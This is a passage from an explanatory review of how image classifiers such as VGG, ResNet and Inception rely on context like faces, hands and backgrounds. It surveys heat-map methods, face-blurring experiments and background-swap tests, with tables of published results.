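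The three networks seem to associate grass with different labels. The results don't show that Inception-v3 relies on context more than the other two, because "hare" is also a guess based on grass. They also don't show that Inception-v3 needs grass to recognise a ball, and Li, Jiang and colleagues note that it classifies balls correctly in most cases. Testing whether it needs grass would require photographs of balls without grass. With three pictures per test, the preference for balls could also be specific to the copy of Inception-v3 that the researchers used.

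Generated pictures can also show people as context. The same paper cites 2015 work by Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google, in which the pictures generated for "dumbbell" always included a muscular weightlifter. The network had apparently learned from photographs of people lifting dumbbells.

### Maps vary with the method

Samek and Müller (2017), in *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that a heat map depends on both the classifier and the explanation method. In a photograph of a scooter in a street, for example, sensitivity analysis, which marks the pixels with the largest gradients, highlighted empty road, while LRP highlighted the scooter. Samek and colleagues explain that adding something like a motorbike to the empty road would raise the score for "scooter", so the network is sensitive to those pixels even though they contributed little to its answer. Someone who saw only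 the sensitivity map might conclude that the network relied on the street.

Some methods also depend on a reference picture. Zhang and colleagues found that two of them, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, tended to credit dark pixels when the reference was white and light pixels when it was black. The choice of reference, which has nothing to do with the network, could therefore change whether a dark instrument looks more important than the pale wall behind it.

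Researchers test heat maps by adding or removing the highest-ranked pixels. Zhang and colleagues started from a black picture, restored the photograph's highest-ranked pixels in steps, and measured how quickly accuracy recovered. A score of 1 would mean every answer was right from the start.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Gradient | 0.166 | 0.224 |
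| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.286 |
| RISE (random covering) | 0.260 | 0.297 |
| LRP | 0.346 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.534 | 0.638 |
| A-FMI | 0.591 | 0.651 |

Results differ far more between methods than between the two networks under any one method. The test also favours maps with compact regions, since a network can recognise an intact dog's head more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. LRP did better in a removal test that Samek and colleagues' 2018 slides describe. On 5,040 photographs, researchers replaced up to 100 patches of 9×9 pixels with random values, in the order given by each map. LRP outperformed sensitivity analysis and an older method called deconvolution, but the test didn't include Grad-CAM.

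A heat map can pass such tests and still misrepresent the role of context. *Lost in Context* (2024) altered the surroundings of objects and found that several explanation methods attributed some importance to the context even when it contained no information. A comparison of architectures would therefore need a baseline, such as the importance each network's maps attribute to a plain grey background.

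### What individual units detect

A heat map describes one prediction. Another approach is to look for units that respond to the same thing in many photographs. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the regions where a unit responds most strongly with the regions that people have outlined as objects, parts, materials or other concepts. The unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap is more than 4% of the combined area. By this measure, ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

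The ranking doesn't simply follow depth or width. GoogLeNet has more layers than VGG, and its final map has 1,024 channels to VGG's 512. But in a modified AlexNet, widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels added many detectors, while widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more.

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) found more detectors for object parts in VGG-16 than in AlexNet, after both were trained further to locate objects. Most of these detectors responded to large parts, such as heads and torsos, or to distinctive ones, such as wheels and wings. Few responded to small parts such as eyes, tails and headlights, so the small holes of a harmonica might also be hard to detect. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes had fewer part detectors than one trained on objects, so the training task also affected the count.

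A network can have more part detectors without relying more on parts. A detector contributes nothing to the score for "harmonica" if the last layer gives it a weight of zero. A network with more detectors may also have more for context, including faces and hands. For example, a wider network that adds ten units for parts of instruments and twenty for parts of people could rely more on the player.

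*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* shows that a network can detect faces in a photograph without relying mainly on them to classify it. In a photograph of people and a dog, the most active channel in the network's fifth layer responded to the people's faces, but the label's score fell most when the grey square covered the dog.

### Fingers and hands as evidence

Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that avoid the need to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with 1×1 filters in place of most of the 3×3 ones, so each final unit responds to a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every patch separately for each label and averages the results. A map of these scores fully accounts for the prediction, because nothing outside a patch can affect that patch's score.

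BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches and roughly matched AlexNet's accuracy with 17-pixel patches. Some of their strongest evidence came from context. For tench, a freshwater fish, high-scoring patches often showed fingers, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

An ordinary ResNet-50 may not use fingers in the same way, because it can also use larger shapes. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely standard networks resemble BagNets by masking several regions of a photograph. In a BagNet, masking well-separated regions together changes the score by the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. VGG-16 came fairly close to this, and deeper networks departed from it more. Deeper networks seem to depend more on how parts of the picture combine, but those parts could be a harmonica's holes and cover, or a harmonica and a mouth. *FaCT* (2025)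 presents networks in which researchers can trace exactly how much each learned concept contributes to a label's score, including concepts that cover larger patterns than a BagNet can use.

Hands also helped a network recognise objects in *Going Deeper into First-Person Activity Recognition* (2016), which used video from cameras worn on people's heads. The researchers first trained one network to find hands, then retrained it to find the object in use, so that it would treat hands as a clue. A second network identified the object from a cropped picture, which often contained a large area of hand, and maps of its activity showed that it had learned features of the hands as well. The study used one design, so it can't show whether VGG, ResNet and Inception would differ in their use of hands. The comparisons of those architectures cover animals' heads, grass and backgrounds, but none tests whether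 one network relies more than another on a person's face or hands.

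## Tests that remove faces and hands from images

Hiding the faces in photographs and measuring the drop in accuracy tests a classifier's reliance on faces more directly than a heat map does. Yang and colleagues did this for the whole ImageNet competition collection. A commercial face detector marked the faces, and paid online workers corrected its boxes. The team found 562,626 faces in 243,198 photographs, or 17% of the collection, although only three of the 1,000 labels describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

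Faces appear in 58.9% of clothing photographs and 47.6% of musical instrument photographs, but only 1.7% of bird photographs. In 106 categories, more than half of the photographs contain a face. A network therefore has many more chances to learn faces as context for a harmonica than for a finch.

The researchers hid the faces in two ways. In one, they covered each face with flat grey, the average colour of the training photographs. In the other, they blurred it, which left some information but affected a larger area, because they first extended each face box on every side by a tenth of its diagonal. This increases the area of a square box by about 65%.

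### Networks retrained without clear faces

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained 15 networks from scratch separately on the original, blurred and covered photographs, and tested each one on the kind it had trained on. They repeated every run three times with different random seeds. Averaged over the 15 networks, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.7 points with blurring and 0.9 points with covering.

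The table gives the losses for the VGGs and ResNets. The ± values are standard errors of the losses, calculated from the published standard errors of the accuracies.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy, original photographs (%) | Loss with blurred faces (points) | Loss with covered faces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 68.9 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| VGG-13 | 69.9 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| VGG-16 | 71.7 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.1 |
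| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 0.8 ± 0.0 | 1.2 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.1 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.9 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.3 |

No trend with depth remains in either family. The largest gap between ResNets under blurring is 0.4 points, between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, with a standard error of about 0.5. The loss rises slightly again from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. The four VGGs all lose about the same amount.

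The difference between the families is clearer. With covered faces, the VGGs lose 1.15 points on average and the ResNets 0.72. The gap is more than three standard errors, though three runs per network give only a rough estimate of the error. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gap, since VGG-19 and ResNet-34 are about equally accurate but VGG-19 loses 0.5 points more. With blurred faces, the gap between the families is only 0.15 points, which is within the error.

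The networks could learn other cues during retraining, so the VGGs may have had larger losses because ResNets are better at finding substitutes for faces, not because ordinary ResNets use faces less.

### Ordinary networks tested on hidden faces

In a supplementary test, Yang and colleagues took 24 networks trained on ordinary photographs and tested them, without retraining, on photographs with hidden faces. The networks included two wide ResNets and, unlike in the main experiment, two Inception networks (GoogLeNet and Inception-v3). They report only top-5 accuracy for this test and give no standard errors.

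| Network | Top-5 accuracy, original photographs (%) | Loss with blurred faces (points) | Loss with grey-covered faces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 89.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 88.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| VGG-11 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| VGG-16 | 90.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| VGG-19 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
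| ResNet-101 | 93.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 94.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 94.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

These losses look small partly because most of the test photographs contain no face, so hiding faces leaves them unchanged and the whole loss comes from the others. If 17% of the photographs contain faces, an average loss of 0.7 points from blurring means a loss of about 4 points on those photographs, and an average loss of 1.1 points from grey covers means a loss of about 6.5.

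Depth has no consistent effect here either. As the networks get deeper, the loss from grey covers falls from 1.3 to 1.0 points among the ResNets but rises from 1.0 to 1.2 among the VGGs. The gap between the two families disappears, with both losing about 1.1 points on average. The wide ResNets lose 0 to 0.2 points less than ordinary ResNets of the same depth, so there is no sign that extra width makes a network depend more on faces.

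Inception-v3 lost the most accuracy when grey covers were used, but this is weak evidence that it depends more on faces than the other networks do. Its top-5 accuracy on the original photographs was 88.7%, well below the 94.4% its designers published. This suggests that the test didn't suit the network, possibly because Inception-v3 normally takes larger pictures. With blurred faces, it lost no more accuracy than GoogLeNet.

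Part of every loss in accuracy comes from how the researchers hid the faces. Blue covers hide exactly as much as grey ones, but they lowered the 24 networks' accuracy by an average of 1.5 points instead of 1.1. Clear faces can also be unfamiliar, as they were to the networks trained on blurred faces. When Yang and colleagues tested these networks, average top-1 accuracy was 69.4% on blurred photographs and 69.1% on the originals. The clear faces contained more information, but the networks had never learned to use it.

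### Harmonicas, masks and snorkels

In the main experiment, blurring lowered top-5 accuracy by 8.93 points for harmonicas, 8.71 for masks, and 6.00 for snorkels, averaged over the 15 architectures. In all three categories, faces overlap the object heavily, covering 25% to 31% of its box.

Across all 1,000 categories, the correlation between this overlap and the loss of top-5 accuracy was 0.46, so overlap accounts for about a fifth of the variation in loss between categories. The loss correlated about as strongly (0.44) with the share of the whole picture that the blur covered. The average loss was 0.30 points where the blur covered less than 1% of the picture and 4.04 points where it covered at least 8%.

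Neither correlation shows whether accuracy fell because the blur removed context or because it hid part of the object, and extending the face boxes increased the overlap between the blur and the object. Yang and colleagues favour the overlap as the explanation. Their one harmonica example is consistent with this, since ResNet-152's Grad-CAM map was on the instrument in the original photograph but missed it in the blurred one. However, one photograph isn't enough to explain the result for the whole category. A better test would blur an equally large part of the harmonica in photographs without a player, or hide only the upper half of the face.

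Retraining can also change a category's accuracy for reasons unrelated to faces. Top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most photographs of either breed contain no human face. The two breeds look nearly identical, and the retrained networks chose the husky label more often. Top-5 accuracy barely changed.

The category figures average over architectures, so they don't show whether VGG-19 loses more accuracy than ResNet-50 on harmonicas. The overall losses can't show this either, because a network could depend heavily on faces for a few dozen categories and still lose only a fraction of a point across all 1,000.

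### Removing people and hands

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) removed whole people from images rather than only their faces. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with an outline around each object, so they could cover a tennis player without covering the racket. Covering the people changed the classifier's prediction about the racket 63% of the time.

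Unaltered photographs gave a similar result. The classifier recognised 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without them. Rackets may be harder to recognise in photographs without players for other reasons, and grey covers may confuse a network, but the two tests agree despite having different weaknesses. The classifier rarely answered "tennis racket" just because a person was present, since its accuracy on photographs without rackets was only 0.5 percentage points lower when they included people.

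In one photograph, a gradient heat map seemed to show that the classifier wasn't using the player, but the classifier no longer recognised the racket once the player was covered. These results come from a single baseline classifier, so they can't show whether depth or width matters. They also don't separate the effect of the hand on the racket from that of the rest of the body.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) comes closest to testing hands. It studied a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because the units of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet labels, online workers judged whether each of the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the label's score responded to the object or to something else. They judged that 160 of the 1,160 units responded to something else, including one for the label "Band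 Aid" that responded to fingers.

Singla and Feizi then chose the 65 training photographs of plasters in which this unit was most active, and added weak random noise to the regions that activated it. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by 41.5 percentage points, or 27 of the 65 photographs. People could still recognise the fingers and the plaster, so the network was sensitive to a fairly small change. But some of the noise may have fallen on the plaster, much as the blur fell on the harmonica, because a plaster is usually wrapped around a finger and the soft-edged regions only roughly follow what they mark.

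The paper also compared ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 and two sizes of EfficientNet, a more recent convolutional family. Adding noise to spurious cues reduced accuracy by similar amounts in all four, and adding it to the objects reduced accuracy about as much. So Wide ResNet-50 was no more sensitive to context than ResNet-50. The comparison pooled all the cues, mostly things like water, branches and food, and gave no separate result for fingers.

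*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, a 2022 follow-up, extended the noise tests to 42 networks and 985 labels. It found that ordinary ResNets were more sensitive to the object than either transformers or ResNets trained to resist deliberate changes to images. These comparisons involve different designs and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of depth or width. None of these studies masked or cropped out hands and compared the effect on VGG, ResNet and Inception.

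### Catalogues of cues that involve people

For 15 ImageNet labels, the five most important units all responded to something other than the object. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides outlines of the objects in these categories. Ten of the 15 are things that people wear or use in sport, including sunglasses, swimming caps, snorkels, skis and volleyballs. The cues outside the object included skiers for skis, and people and water for snorkels. A ResNet-50 was less accurate on photographs where such cues were weak.

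The researchers also covered the objects and left the context visible. They first retrained the last layer of two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S, to choose among only these 15 labels, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 7%. With a grey rectangle over the object, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.4%, and DeiT-S's from 96.8% to 80.5%.

Context alone was therefore often enough to identify the object, particularly for the transformer. But guessing from context is easier with only 15 labels, since few of them are associated with water or snow. When the researchers instead added weak noise to the object or its surroundings, the two networks were almost equally biased toward context. Neither test separated people from the rest of the scene.

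The objects in these categories tend to be small and off-centre, and ImageNet's standard crop sometimes removes them entirely. Similarly, *Corner Cases* (2025) found stronger spurious cues in photographs where the object is smaller or further from the centre.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues strong enough to produce a label without the object. They found 322 such cues across 233 ImageNet labels. Hockey players were a cue for "puck", and in one test, all 75 photographs of hockey players without a puck received that label. The researchers also identified hands as a cue for king snakes, which people often hold up for the camera, but they used a looser criterion that didn't require hands alone to produce the label.

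People are less prominent in *SpurLens* (2025), a more recent catalogue of the cues that models use. *SpurLens* tested five models that process both images and text, and the strongest cues for a tench were nets, docks, reeds and fishing rods, whereas BagNets relied on anglers' fingers. GPT-4 proposed the candidate cues, so the method would have missed fingers if GPT-4 hadn't suggested them.

Neuhaus and colleagues also compared architectures, using 75 photographs of each of 100 cues, all without the matching object. They scored each network by how often it gives the object's label a higher probability on a random photograph of the object than on a random photograph of the cue. A score of 1 means the object always ranks higher, and lower scores mean more reliance on the cue.

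| Network | Training photographs | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8 | 0.748 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 82.0 | 0.783 |
| ResNeXt-101 (64 groups) | ImageNet | 83.2 | 0.779 |
| ResNetV2-50 | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 84.0 | 0.887 |
| ResNetV2-152 | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 84.9 | 0.895 |

The paper reports no clear trend by architecture. ResNet-101 scores much worse than ResNet-50, which alone would suggest that depth increases reliance on context, but the other two pairs show almost no difference. The networks were pretrained models from a public library, so even those in the same family may have been trained differently.

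The choice of photographs also affects the scores, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four selected networks mislabeled it. This puts those four, including a ResNeXt-101, at a disadvantage. The comparison has no VGG or Inception networks, and most of its cues are things like bird feeders, graffiti and flags.

Training data made a more consistent difference. Networks first trained on the larger ImageNet generally scored higher. That dataset has separate labels for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so a network trained on it has to distinguish a flag from a flagpole. The standard ImageNet's 1,000 labels include no hands or faces, so ordinary training never requires a network to distinguish a harmonica from the hands and face of the person playing it.

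## Experiments that remove or swap an object's surroundings

Hiding the people in a photograph tests only one kind of context. Other experiments remove or replace everything outside the object, usually by cutting the object out and pasting it onto a plain canvas or into another scene. They can't separate the effect of a player's hands from that of the room, but some directly compare Inception with VGG, or shallow ResNets with deep ones.

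### Adding an object's parts one at a time

In *'Part'ly first among equals*, Sarvadevabhatla, Venkatraman and Babu (2016) tested how well four networks recognise incomplete objects, with and without their surroundings. They took 1,850 objects from PASCAL photographs in which each object part was outlined. The objects fell into 12 categories, such as bicycles, buses, horses and people. For each object, they made a sequence of pictures that usually began with a single part and added the others one by one until the whole object was visible. The order of the parts depended on where people had looked in an eye-tracking study.

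In one version, the researchers placed the parts on a black canvas. In another, they blacked out only the box around the object, so the road or grass just outside the box stayed visible as they filled in the parts.

The networks had trained on ImageNet, whose labels are more specific than PASCAL's categories. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for answers close in meaning to the correct category, based on the distance between words in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. Their dissimilarity score for a sequence of N pictures is

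D = 1 − (Σ_j w_j × x_j) / (Σ_j w_j), with w_j = (N − j + 1)/N

Here x_j is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the network's answer for picture j and the correct category. The weight w_j is largest for the earliest pictures, which show the least of the object. A lower D is better. For a sequence of three pictures with similarities of 0.4, 0.7 and 1, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so D = 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4.

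| Network | Error on whole objects (%) | D, parts on black | D, parts within surroundings | Improvement (%) | D, very blurred scene | D, less blurred scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 24 | 0.526 | 0.432 | 18.0 | 0.454 | 0.349 |
| VGG-19 | 25 | 0.414 | 0.415 | −0.3 | 0.363 | 0.288 |
| Network in Network | 32 | 0.479 | 0.449 | 6.2 | 0.469 | 0.388 |
| AlexNet | 35 | 0.450 | 0.447 | 0.6 | 0.445 | 0.380 |

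In the last two columns, the whole photograph was visible but blurred, and each part came into focus as the researchers added it.

The surroundings improved GoogLeNet's score by 18% and made almost no difference to VGG-19's. Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues believe that GoogLeNet's Inception modules help it capture context, but they didn't test this, for example by comparing versions of a network with and without the modules.

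The black canvas could explain the result just as well. GoogLeNet's score on black is unusual because it is the worst of the four, although GoogLeNet makes the fewest errors on whole objects. With surroundings, it scores between VGG-19 and AlexNet. The worse a network did on black, the more it gained from the surroundings, as one would expect if the surroundings helped mainly by replacing some of the black.

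Network in Network, a 2013 design, has no Inception modules, yet it gained 6%. Like GoogLeNet, it averages its final map over all positions, whereas AlexNet and VGG-19 end in fully connected layers. When a single wheel sits on a black canvas, most of the averaged positions are black and may dilute the evidence from the wheel.

The blurred pictures are also evidence against the Inception explanation. GoogLeNet scored much worse than VGG-19 on them, even though they show the whole scene and contain no black areas. GoogLeNet may just perform poorly on unnatural pictures. It did improve the most when the scene was sharper. The paper reports an improvement of 30%, but its scores give 23%, close to VGG-19's 21%.

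Putting the objects in the wrong surroundings would help settle the question. If GoogLeNet uses the road to recognise a bus, a kitchen background shouldn't help it, but if the black canvas is the problem, a kitchen might help almost as much as a road.

### Deeper ResNets and unfamiliar backgrounds

In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) cut out objects from 27 ImageNet categories, including acoustic guitars, grand pianos and microphones. They placed the objects on white backgrounds, in scenes where the object usually appears (congruent) and in scenes where it usually doesn't (incongruent). The backgrounds were places rather than people, so the study doesn't cover hands or faces.

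The researchers tested seven ResNets, with 6, 10, 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and counted a network's answer as correct if the right label was among its top five. They also tested 40 people but excluded two because of technical problems. Participants saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, then a scrambled image, and then chose from the 27 categories.

People did best on white backgrounds, worse on congruent ones and worst on incongruent ones. The networks also did worst on incongruent backgrounds, but they did at least as well on congruent backgrounds as on white. The gap in performance between congruent and incongruent backgrounds was largest in the 6-layer and 10-layer networks and shrank as depth increased. The deepest networks' performance depended much less on which of the three backgrounds was used.

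This is the most direct evidence about depth, and it suggests that deeper networks rely less on context. However, the paper's formal test of the gap compares only the 152-layer network with the 6-layer one, which differ in more than depth. The 6-layer network has no residual connections, and the researchers trained it themselves but downloaded the others already trained.

Accuracy also rose with depth, which can shrink the gap even if backgrounds affect every network's errors in the same proportion. If incongruent backgrounds doubled every network's errors, a network that misses 20% of objects on congruent backgrounds would lose 20 percentage points of accuracy, while one that misses 5% would lose only 5.

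Seijdel and colleagues added random noise to the object, the background or both to find out which parts of the picture the networks used. Noise on the object lowered accuracy modestly when the background was congruent and severely when it was incongruent. Noise on an incongruent background raised accuracy. The networks therefore used the background as well as the object, which improved accuracy only when the two were congruent and otherwise reduced it.

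The researchers then slid a grey square across each picture, as in an occlusion map, and calculated the fraction by which the correct label's score fell. Covering the background lowered the score less in deeper networks, but so did covering the object when the background was white or congruent. Deeper networks may simply have more evidence left when part of a picture is hidden.

In that case, the balance between object and background could stay the same. Suppose covering the object removes 40% of a shallow network's score and 20% of a deep one's, while covering the background removes 10% and 5%. The object is then four times as important as the background in both networks. The paper reports no such decline in the object's importance on incongruent backgrounds, so the balance may have shifted there. The comparison also includes only pictures that each network classified correctly, which differ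 between networks.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained ResNets with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 photographs of birds, elephants, zebras and horses. They trained each network on either whole photographs or objects with their backgrounds removed, using ten random seeds. All four learned faster at first from the cut-out objects, but only the 6-layer and 10-layer networks reached 95% of their best accuracy significantly sooner. The deeper networks seem to learn to ignore the background even when it isn't removed. But cutting out an object also reveals its exact outline, which may have helped the shallow networks.

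The researchers also tested CORnets, which are modelled on the brain's visual system. The change from CORnet-Z, a simple network, to CORnet-S, which passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, looked much like the change from 6 to 18 layers in the ResNets. Repeated processing could therefore matter more than depth itself, although the CORnets also differ in their number of weights.

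### Matching and random backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a test built from nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, including dogs, fish, vehicles and musical instruments. The test set has 450 photographs per class, each in several versions.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From another photograph of the same class |
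| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | From the next class on the list |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged |

The main measure of reliance on context is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain pasted objects, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should remove most of the effect of pasting. That effect can be large. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 13.9 points from the original photographs to Mixed-Same, and by another 6.0 points from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. Part of the first drop may come from context, since two photographs of the same broad class can have different backgrounds.

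The table gives results for networks trained on all of ImageNet and for networks trained only on the nine classes. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, is each network's error rate on Mixed-Rand divided by its error rate on Mixed-Same.

| Network | Training photographs | Mixed-Same accuracy (%) | Mixed-Rand accuracy (%) | Background gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
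| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Nine classes | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |

Width has no consistent effect. The wide ResNet has a larger gap than the ordinary one after training on ImageNet, but a smaller gap after training on the nine classes. With 4,050 test pictures, sampling error could move each gap by about a percentage point, and retraining the same network might give a different result.

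The choice of training photographs matters more, since ResNet-50's gap is more than twice as large after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. Splitting the broad classes into more specific labels reduced the gap by 2.3 points, but adding more photographs of the same classes barely changed it.

The researchers concluded that more accurate networks tend to depend less on backgrounds, because the gap generally shrinks as ImageNet accuracy rises. Among all five networks trained on the nine classes, the least accurate lost 22.0 points when the background stopped matching, and the most accurate lost 13.0. But the ratio of error rates was higher for the most accurate network, at 2.4, than for the least accurate, at 1.9. The researchers' conclusion therefore depends partly on which measure one uses.

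Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a network relies on the background to classify an image correctly. For about 35% of the photographs, a network classified the original correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. This is probably an overestimate, because cutting and pasting the object causes some of the errors. In a harsher test, they searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background caused the network to predict the background's class instead of the object's.

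Training on Mixed-Rand pictures, whose backgrounds don't help identify the object, removed most of this reliance. Compared with training on the original photographs, it raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the originals. The network trained this way scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, where guessing gives 11%. Training pictures can therefore greatly change how much a network uses context, even when its architecture stays the same.

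ImageNet-9 may underestimate the importance of hands. The program that cuts out each object starts from the box around it. If the program keeps some of the fingers or face inside a harmonica's box, they move to the new background with the harmonica and still provide context.

### Networks that see only the background

*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with the box around each object blacked out. It correctly labelled 14.4% of the test pictures from 1,000 possible labels, against 0.1% for guessing. With the labels merged into 127 broader ones, its accuracy rose to 41.7%, compared with 18.4% for people. When only the object was visible, people did better than AlexNet (81.3% against 75.3%). The human figures come from just 256 pictures.

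An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs classified only 3.8% of the background pictures correctly using the 1,000 labels. Backgrounds therefore contain much more information than an ordinary AlexNet can use when the object is missing. The black boxes may also have lowered its accuracy, since its training photographs didn't contain them. When Zhu and colleagues cropped the test photographs to the object, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 50.7%, so the surroundings did help somewhat.

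A blacked-out box still reveals the object's size and rough shape. Xiao and colleagues checked how much this helps by training a network on objects against black backgrounds, from which it could learn nothing about scenery. It still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Some of the accuracy on these pictures therefore comes from the box itself. For instance, a long, thin box in the lower half of a face would suggest a harmonica.

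*Time for a Background Check!* painted the object's bounding box white in 31,801 ImageNet photographs and found that more accurate networks could get more labels right without the object. Every network scored low.

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified photographs (%) | Accuracy with the object painted white (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7 | 1.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.7 | 2.3 |
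| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6 | 3.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, largest version | 87.4 | 5.9 |

Accuracy on backgrounds rises with depth and width, but also with ordinary accuracy, so these figures can't separate the effects of the three. The largest ResNeXt was also trained on about a billion images, far more than the ResNets. The difference between ResNet-101 and the wide ResNet-50 is about 230 photographs.

Incomplete boxes could explain part of the trend. In some photographs of ants, for example, the boxes cover only some of the ants, and a better network is more likely to recognise the uncovered ones. The paper compares each network with ResNet-18 to allow for this, assuming that errors in the boxes affect all networks. But if better networks gain more from the uncovered ants, the comparison doesn't remove the problem.

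The same study kept the objects and replaced their backgrounds with plain white or a texture. Every network lost accuracy, but more accurate networks lost less. Both trends match *Noise or Signal*, where better networks could extract more from a background alone but had smaller background gaps.

### An index for comparing architectures

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, used an index that partly allows for differences in accuracy:

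scene incongruence = (A_c − A_i) / (A_c + A_i)

Here A_c is accuracy on congruent backgrounds and A_i is accuracy on incongruent ones. A score of zero means that accuracy is the same on both. A network that falls from 90% to 80% and one that falls from 45% to 40% both score 0.059, although the first loses twice as many percentage points.

Rajesh and colleagues calculated the index for 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including VGGs, ResNets, Inception networks and several kinds of vision transformer. All 14 had positive scores, so none of these architectures removes the effect of context. The researchers plotted the individual scores without listing them, and they didn't test whether the differences between families were larger than expected by chance. They included only two networks from each family, too few to establish a trend with depth.

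For the ImageNet-trained networks in *Noise or Signal*, with Mixed-Same as the congruent condition, the index is 0.11 for MobileNet-v3, 0.08 for EfficientNet-b0, 0.04 for ResNet-50 and 0.06 for the wide ResNet-50. Here the index is consistent with the background gap, unlike the ratio of error rates. The index compares correct answers rather than errors, so a network that rarely makes mistakes scores low even if an unfamiliar background doubles its errors.

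### Small objects and objects in the hand

Context helps people recognize small objects much more than large ones. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019), people briefly saw either a whole scene or only the part inside a box around one object. For the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels across in a 1,024 × 1,280 picture, they were 4.7 times as accurate with the whole scene. For the largest, 224 to 288 pixels across, they were only 1.1 times as accurate. The paper also shows an object in an unusual setting that VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all misidentified, but it doesn't compare the models' error rates.

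*Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition* (Wu, Wu and Kreiman, 2018) found that access to the rest of the scene helped VGG-16 more than replacing it with a deeper network did. Given only the box around each object in COCO photographs, VGG-16 recognised 35.3% of the objects and the deeper ResNet-50 recognised 38.8%. Adding a small second network that received the rest of the scene raised VGG-16's accuracy to 41.1%.

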